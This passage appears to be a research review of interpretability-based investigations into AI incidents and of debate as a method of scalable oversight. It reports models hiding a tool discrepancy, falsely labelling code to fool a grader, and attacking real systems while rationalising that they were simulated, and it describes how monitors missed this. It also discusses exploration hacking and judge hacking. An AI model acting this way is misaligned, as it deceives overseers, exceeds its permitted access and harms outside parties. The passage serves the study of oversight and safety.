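During the audit before Opus 4.6's release, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. It had been told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately.

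The user got the right number, so the concern was that Opus did not mention the tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that answer in its reply. They also referred to deception and to something being incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave its answer. The team concluded that Opus had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

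An attribution graph matched the account of the calculation. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, before calling the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Opus drew on both when it answered, but more strongly on its own earlier result. The graph used features from a sparse autoencoder and did not depend on the verbalizer's choice of words, so the match is real support for the account. A stronger test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature and see whether Opus then reported 492.

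The graph can't show whether Opus meant to deceive the user, because it would look the same whether Opus was correcting a faulty tool in good faith or hiding the fault. The team's view that Opus had no plan to deceive is based on the lack of any reference to deception at earlier tokens. This is weak evidence, because an NLA can miss even what a model has written out, as it did in the blackmail test.

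### A false label in a script

The third case comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shorthand commands that expand into longer code. It used a macro anyway, and near the top of the script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written output didn't explain why. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

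Anyone who reads the script can confirm that it contains a macro and that the label is false. The script doesn't show who the label was for, or whether the model meant to trick anyone. The verbalizer might have inferred a motive from the script, much as a person would, since a macro with a false label looks like an attempt to fool somebody. One way to test the verbalizer's account would be to remove every sign that the task would be graded and see whether the label disappeared.

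It is plausible that Mythos Preview was trying to deceive a grader, but this is largely untested. The closest experiment the team reports, the one with the reward formula for even numbers, used Opus 4.6 and a much simpler task.

The behaviour may also be better evidence about training than about the finished model. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST, reports Anthropic's statement that nearly all severe incidents came from earlier internal versions. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

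### When a model writes that nothing is real

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had regularly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic took these statements to be what Claude believed.

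In September, Anthropic revised its explanation of the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also covers a fourth incident found later. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

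Most of the evidence for the new view came from transcripts and reruns. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as signs of a real system. In the original transcript, the model had clearly labelled evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1 percent of its actions.

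The investigators also edited the transcript at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to a harmful plan, then reran the model from there. When the edits gave stronger signs that the network was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45 percent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from going ahead. The model's stated belief therefore had little influence on what it did.

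### What the activations added

Anthropic used two tools, an NLA and the template lens (T-lens), to look for uncertainty that didn't appear in Mythos 5's written output. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation just before a particular word in a large body of text. If an activation closely resembles the average for "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if the next word it writes is a confident one.

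In sentences where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6 percent of token positions, slightly more than the 8.2 percent in a matched set of sentences. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19 percent) the NLA's text indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic counted only cases where nothing in the surrounding reasoning indicated this, so the NLA wasn't simply repeating what Mythos 5 had written.

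However, these descriptions may not reveal a hidden belief. Some describe a website or database as "real". The verbalizer might use that word because Mythos 5 doubted that the network was simulated, or because the activation represented a familiar commercial service and the verbalizer has information that such services exist. Repeating the count on tests where the network really was simulated would help separate these possibilities.

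The investigators also paused the transcripts and asked the models whether they might be causing harm. In 2,430 answers, Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. The NLA repeatedly described 103 of these answers (4 percent) as rationalisations, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted if at least ten tokens had such descriptions in at least three of five NLA runs. This threshold guards only against one-off inventions by the NLA. Anthropic notes that the phrase may just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated.

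In 225 of 300 answers, an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents said it would not continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable rationalisation signal in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no such signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

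That contrast is more convincing if the comparison group was large. If it was only the 15 answers left over from this question, a signal that occurs in 10 of every 210 answers would be absent from all 15 nearly half the time, since (200/210)¹⁵ is about 0.48. Anthropic found little else in this model's activations while it worked, except at one point where the model had established that its internet access was real and kept constructing reasons to continue.

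Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal beliefs. Despite what happened in July, it has the most confidence in written reasoning and follow-up answers, because researchers have the most experience with them. The later assessment no longer takes the model's account at face value and compares what the model wrote with what it did.

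In another incident, investigators had less need for internal evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 openly wrote that its target was a real website, but it assumed that the target was part of the exercise. When investigators added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of reruns in which Opus acted against the target fell from about 69 to 23 percent. They thus identified the assumption of permission as a cause of the behaviour without examining activations.

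It remained unclear whether Mythos 5 had sincerely misjudged its situation or had partly recognized the truth and argued itself out of believing it. The difference matters to developers because the two faults may need different remedies, and a model that conceals its doubts is harder to oversee. Activations provide more direct evidence on this question than reruns do, but the results were too weak to answer it.

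### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the conditions were different because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that nobody came to real-world harm.

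Lindsey cites Anthropic's assessment of this incident as an example of the forensic work its interpretability team has invested in. Lindsey thinks such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its context drove its decisions.

The institute's own investigators used other methods. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation, studied the model's behaviour and written reasoning, and asked it what was in scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

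Anthropic found the same mismatch between words and conduct in the earlier incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An evaluator who follows this advice can call the behaviour a failure without first establishing what the model believed. The internal evidence would then mainly help explain the failure.

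### Monitors that read activations

Investigations begin after harm has occurred, so developers also want tools that alert them to problems while a model is working or soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, in which automated systems review a model's work without delaying it, from measures that block an action.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Offline monitors that read the chain of thought caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. A monitor that reads activations might avoid this mistake, since it doesn't rely on the model's own account. Another reason to develop such monitors, according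 to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at reasoning without writing it down.

Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Suppose a monitor had applied the NLA to 10 randomly chosen actions from the 234 in the Mythos 5 incident in which the model referred to a simulation. It would have had about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one description that called the environment real. But a monitor that raised an alarm after a single such description would also raise one whenever the verbalizer used the word "real" for some other reason.

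False alarms become a serious problem at the scale developers work on. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found only the four incidents already known. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless transcripts would have produced about 4.8 million false alarms, which another system would have to check. An activation monitor is therefore easier to use as one signal among several than as the sole reason for blocking an action.

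The runs in these incidents also lasted about 10 to 34 hours, far too long for an NLA to describe every position. So a monitor has to choose which positions to read, and it can miss a thought that appears only briefly.

Simpler protections don't depend on interpreting the model. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

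## How debate works and what its theory promises

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Debate doesn't require anyone to interpret a model's activations.

Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and awards the win to the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters have no reason to cooperate. Training makes each debater more likely to argue in ways that win, and the trained model can then answer questions without a debate.

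Researchers hope that honesty will be the winning strategy in debate. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as a claim that researchers have to test in each setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. A debater who switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses, and one unanswered flaw is enough to defeat an argument. The judge therefore doesn't have to compare all the beaches and temperatures. The debate follows a single line of argument, in which each debater attacks what they think is the other's weakest point.

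### Sixteen numbers and one check

Counting prime numbers is a more precise example of how a debate can narrow. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven.

Alice must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again challenges the second count. She claims one prime in 13 to 14 and one in 15 to 16, and Bob challenges the claim about 15 and 16. Alice has to say which of the two is prime, and she chooses 15. The judge finds that 15 is divisible by 3, so Bob wins.

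The judge has done four additions and one check. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a count up to about a trillion would take 40 rounds. If Alice had given the right count for every range, any challenge from Bob would have ended at a true statement.

### The PSPACE result

To find out how far this can go, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI gives H an answer with evidence, H can settle the questions in the class called NP, which includes many puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. With two debaters taking turns, Alice can force a win on a question q if

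∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has a first statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies (y₁), she has a second statement x₂, and so on until H declares her the winner. A textbook theorem shows that every question in PSPACE has this form for some H. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is one of them, because a computer can go through the numbers in turn and store only the current number and the running total. Every question in PSPACE therefore has a polynomial-time judge who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly.

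This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true count for every range that Alice mentions. For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The debaters must also play perfectly, so training has to find the best strategies. Irving and colleagues had no proof that it would, or that slightly imperfect debaters would still be mostly honest.

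The judge must apply its rule without error, and anything the debaters reveal must be genuine. The process in dispute must also be deterministic. If each step of a simulation involves some randomness, Alice can pick outcomes that look plausible individually but are extremely improbable together.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, since a person is not a fixed algorithm. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and they may be unable to judge a dispute about unfamiliar concepts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a suggestion by Irving and Askell that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum level of ability, and the theorem doesn't establish whether people reach that level.

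A later result concerns how much the judge has to read. In the protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If the computation consists of s logic gates, each combining two bits into one, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits. These are the number of the gate Bob chose, the value Alice gave for it, and its two inputs. The judge reads about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion.

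Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any question a polynomial-length debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. In their example, the judge reads about 20 bits for a million-bit input, although the number is higher when the computation is much larger than the input. The judge saves a lot of time in either case, but the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

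### Recognising a digit from six pixels

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment that needed no language, using images of handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. The judge was a neural network trained to name a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, with the rest of the image hidden. It was right 59.4 percent of the time.

In the debate version, two players see the whole image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it must name in advance. They take turns revealing three pixels each. The judge sees only these pixels and chooses whichever of the two digits it scores higher. The players can't fake a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that mislead. The researchers tried all nine false digits for each image, and the honest player beat every one of them on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's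 accuracy was 48.2 percent on random pixels and 85.2 percent in debates.

Making the liar commit to one false digit was important. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 percent. Even with that requirement, some lies probably worked because the players could reveal only non-black pixels. To refute a claim that a 5 was an 8, for example, an honest player would want to show a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke.

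The experiment shows that competition over what to reveal can make a weak judge much more accurate. It doesn't explain how anyone recognised the digit. The researchers gave the honest player the correct label at the start. The player chose its pixels with a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and used the judge's network to check which ones won.

The pixels are therefore good evidence for the label, but the player picked them for their effect on the judge. They don't describe how the player recognized the image, because it didn't recognize it. A saliency map might highlight some of the same pixels, but it is meant to show which ones the classifier's output depends on.

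Debates in words can have the same gap. Barnes and Christiano point out in *Debate update* that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that doesn't match how they reached their belief. For example, an expert may see the answer quickly from experience, then need a much longer argument whose steps a layperson can check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had been running debates between people, with human judges, and had changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, to deal with ambiguity they introduced cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which is at least as large. But in 2020 they reported a tactic they couldn't stop, which they called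 an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can often build an argument containing an error that both sides know is there but neither can find.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob runs a standard test, which quickly shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice argues that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. To know which, he would have to find a factor, and no published method comes close to doing that for a well-chosen number of this size.

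Bob can only guess which part of the range contains a factor, and he must guess again each time Alice divides it. If he guesses wrong even once, he ends up in a range with no factors, where everything Alice says is true. The judge will therefore almost certainly check a true statement and rule for Alice. In contrast, Bob won the debate about primes up to 16 because he could do the counting himself.

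Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find the error proves little. They were more worried about physics questions because, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they had been studying, and these looked much like honest arguments.

Their recipe starts with an answer that may be false. The debater finds a substantial claim that would support the answer and that has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

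Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments and already had around 30 claims in each. To favour the honest side on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident. If an argument needs 30 claims and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 percent. Whether a long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge hears one debater say that it is probably sound and the other say that it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

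Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. This holds if the argument is short enough, or if it fails only when many of its steps are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to limit debate to arguments that the debaters can write out in full. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step. The other, Bob, goes through them and may object to one, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation fails because Bob has time to examine every step. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the argument gets longer, provided that small differences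 in people's judgements don't greatly change the conclusion.

In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study and estimates a 75 percent chance that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters examine only that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also explain that the method uses two competing AIs because competition lets it work even when the judge relies on human opinion, which people can consult but can't write down as a program. A single AI can in theory prove any PSPACE result to a polynomial-time judge, but the known proofs of this need a precise mathematical description of how the judge works, so they don't hold when the judge relies on human opinion.

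The drawback is that Alice must produce an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. There may be no such argument of manageable length to support an expert's intuition, even though part of debate's original appeal was that it could make use of such knowledge.

### Estimating where the error might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of debate in which nobody has to write everything out and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and in the last round the judge's verdict replaces Bob's estimate. When Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, her reward is proportional to the error's size.

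Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that Alice's conclusion is wrong. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1 and she gains little. If she hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the likely discrepancy falls to 0.01.

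The rule can also hurt an honest Alice. A dishonest Bob might lower his probability for every subclaim slightly, so that the doubts together overturn her conclusion but no single one earns her much of a reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for honest arguments only if they are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε,

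P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Reversing the majority would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. Overturning a random quarter of the supporting studies changes each with probability 1/4 and always reverses the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the drug, overturning any one of the 50 is enough, so ρ is 50. A mathematical proof is as fragile as possible, because one false step ruins it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest.

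An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful, but an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average. This guarantee covers the average over many questions, so it allows errors on some. The bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, so researchers can't run it and would have to train him some other way.

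The original version of the paper also defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and co-authored the corrected version of July 2026.

The same three and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, which Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random to examine further. In the example with two thirds of the studies, if Alice's conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting it don't support it. Bob therefore has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim at random. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are false.

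If the argument has d levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would catch the lie 99 percent of the time. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does.

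They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only access to human judgement is through verdicts. The later protocols define more precisely the boundary that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, but don't remove it. They show how to use debate efficiently for arguments on the robust side of that boundary.

### A safety case based on debate

Even a perfect protocol would be only part of the case for trusting an AI. A safety case sets out developers' reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where they plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results.

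The sketch's four main claims are that training has brought the debaters close to the best strategies, that debaters who play those strategies make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, that further training during use keeps the error rate low, and that errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The last claim limits where developers could use the system, because a low error rate gives little protection if a single bad action could be disastrous. Buhl and colleagues therefore imagine two restricted copies of the system. One answers developers' questions but can't run code. The other does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and developers then reset the data centre.

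*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after it has been developed. Engineers in established safety-critical industries instead use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly avoids this problem because it includes a single plan for the training and the setting, and continues into deployment.

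The sketch also needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind. Human judgements must also reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes by judges tend to average out, but shared biases don't. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore calls for procedures that stay safe even when the human answers they rely on are systematically wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this danger judge hacking, where AIs learn to exploit a judge's biases. They cite theoretical work showing that such errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

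The remaining assumption is that the debaters try the strong arguments available to them during training, since training can reinforce only the arguments they make. A debater might avoid a strong counterargument because it doesn't want people to learn of it, which is called exploration hacking. If its opponent did the same, training could appear to have found the best strategies when it had not. One proposed check is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.

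Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and they strongly expect that it will require new techniques for examining a model's internals. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

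## What experiments with debate have found

The proofs about debate, including the PSPACE result, assume debaters who play perfectly and a judge who never misapplies the rule. Experiments test debate with real language models and judges who make mistakes. Most measure whether a judge gets more questions right after a debate. A few recent ones train a model on the judge's verdicts and measure whether the model's answers improve.

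### Stories the judge has not read

Several early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and others tested debates of one or two turns between people. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates did not make judges more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw nothing of the story except short quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, then either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

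log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Moving from 80 to 90 percent on the correct answer gains 0.17, enough to pay for three more rounds. The charge for each round kept judges from simply drawing out the whole story.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of debates and 74 percent of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence, but in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or quotation.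 When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to show.

AI debaters succeeded soon afterwards. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question, with three rounds and at most 900 words per debate. The debater wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges got 88 percent of answers right after debate, 78 percent after consultancy and 60 percent with no help. AI judges got 76, 54 and 48 percent.

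Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were. AI judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the correct answer more, whereas more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. This supports Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the setting favoured the honest debater, who could often end the argument by quoting the right passage, which the judge knew to be genuine.

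### When the judge can see everything

In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and others tested debate on problems in mathematics, code and logic, where the debaters could not quote from a text hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped little in these tests compared with letting the judge answer alone, and that it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Much of debate's earlier success therefore seems to have come from debaters giving the judge facts it lacked.

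The choice of comparison also made debate look better. Half the consultants were assigned to argue for a wrong answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50 percent of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and chose correctly 80 percent of the time, the same judge would be right 80 percent of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that judges agree more often with stronger consultants, which makes the judges less accurate when half the consultants are arguing for a wrong answer. Debate's advantage over this kind of consultancy therefore doesn't show that it would beat a single model that chooses its own answer.

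In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both advantages. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed. A weaker judge could see the whole problem and the solution, and decided whether the solution was correct. The team scored the judge's decisions with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

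Scores were 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of the five pairs of models: Qwen3.5-122B with a smaller Qwen as judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. For the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. For example, a critic might name an input that makes a program fail, and a careful judge can work through that input. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. The team acknowledges that five pairs are too few to separate these conditions from general ability. In a later update that adds mathematics, *When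 does debate help a weak judge?*, they say more simply that the judge must be above a certain level of capability.

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before. For training, this is more valuable than rejecting fewer right solutions, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model to produce more like it.

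Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In theory, debate needs many rounds to narrow a huge argument down to one checkable step. Short programs and logic puzzles don't need this narrowing, so the result is only weak evidence about longer arguments, and no evidence about obfuscated ones, whose flaw neither side can find.

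### People who start out wrong

Outside the laboratory, judges usually already have opinions on the question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with consultancy stayed roughly the same, going from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Consultancy lowered accuracy most among people with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4 to 55.9 percent.

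Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant picked which of two statements they thought was truer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The debaters could not show participants certified quotations, so participants had to decide between competing accounts of the facts.

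In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent (38 of 92 answers correct) before the debate to 57.6 percent (53 of 92) after it. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change well within chance. The study collected 507 human judgments, but these were spread over five conditions.

The gain is statistically significant, but the starting score was unusually low. People who guessed at random after reading would also have improved, from 41 to 50 percent. With 92 people, the final score of 57.6 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The final gap of 9 points between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance in groups of this size. The COVID-19 study found a similar pattern, but this result is weaker evidence than the size of the gain suggests.

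People who were more confident in their answers were right more often. Of all the people who had read debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3 percent were right, compared with 74 percent of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. In group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after them. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

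AI judges started with much higher scores, probably because their training data contained the relevant facts. These are their results when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe:

| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
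| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Debate can't help a model much when the model already has the right answer, but a persuasive liar can still talk it into a wrong one. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment didn't already know the answers, which may be why debate helped them so much.

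In another test, the researchers assigned the AI judges a general belief about each topic, which was true in half the runs and false in the other half. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91 percent of the time with a true belief and 13 percent with a false one. The average over both halves was a little above 50 percent for each of the five commercial models. Debate raised this average to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9 percent for GPT-4o but hardly changed it for the other three. The judges were told both to argue from the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so their answers may show how a model balances conflicting instructions more than how it changes its mind.

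Carro and colleagues also found some support for using diverse juries. When panels of seven different AI judges discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. Judges in the minority on those panels tended to give way, and gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models.

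### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

A debater trained to win may find that it can do so without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far manipulative rhetoric can move human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: anchoring the judge on an early claim, logical fallacies, technical jargon, or sheer length. With one plain debate per story, and two versions of each technique for each side, this made

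4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates

Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The researchers measured the effect as

shift = ½ × [P(A wins when A manipulates) − P(A wins when B manipulates)]

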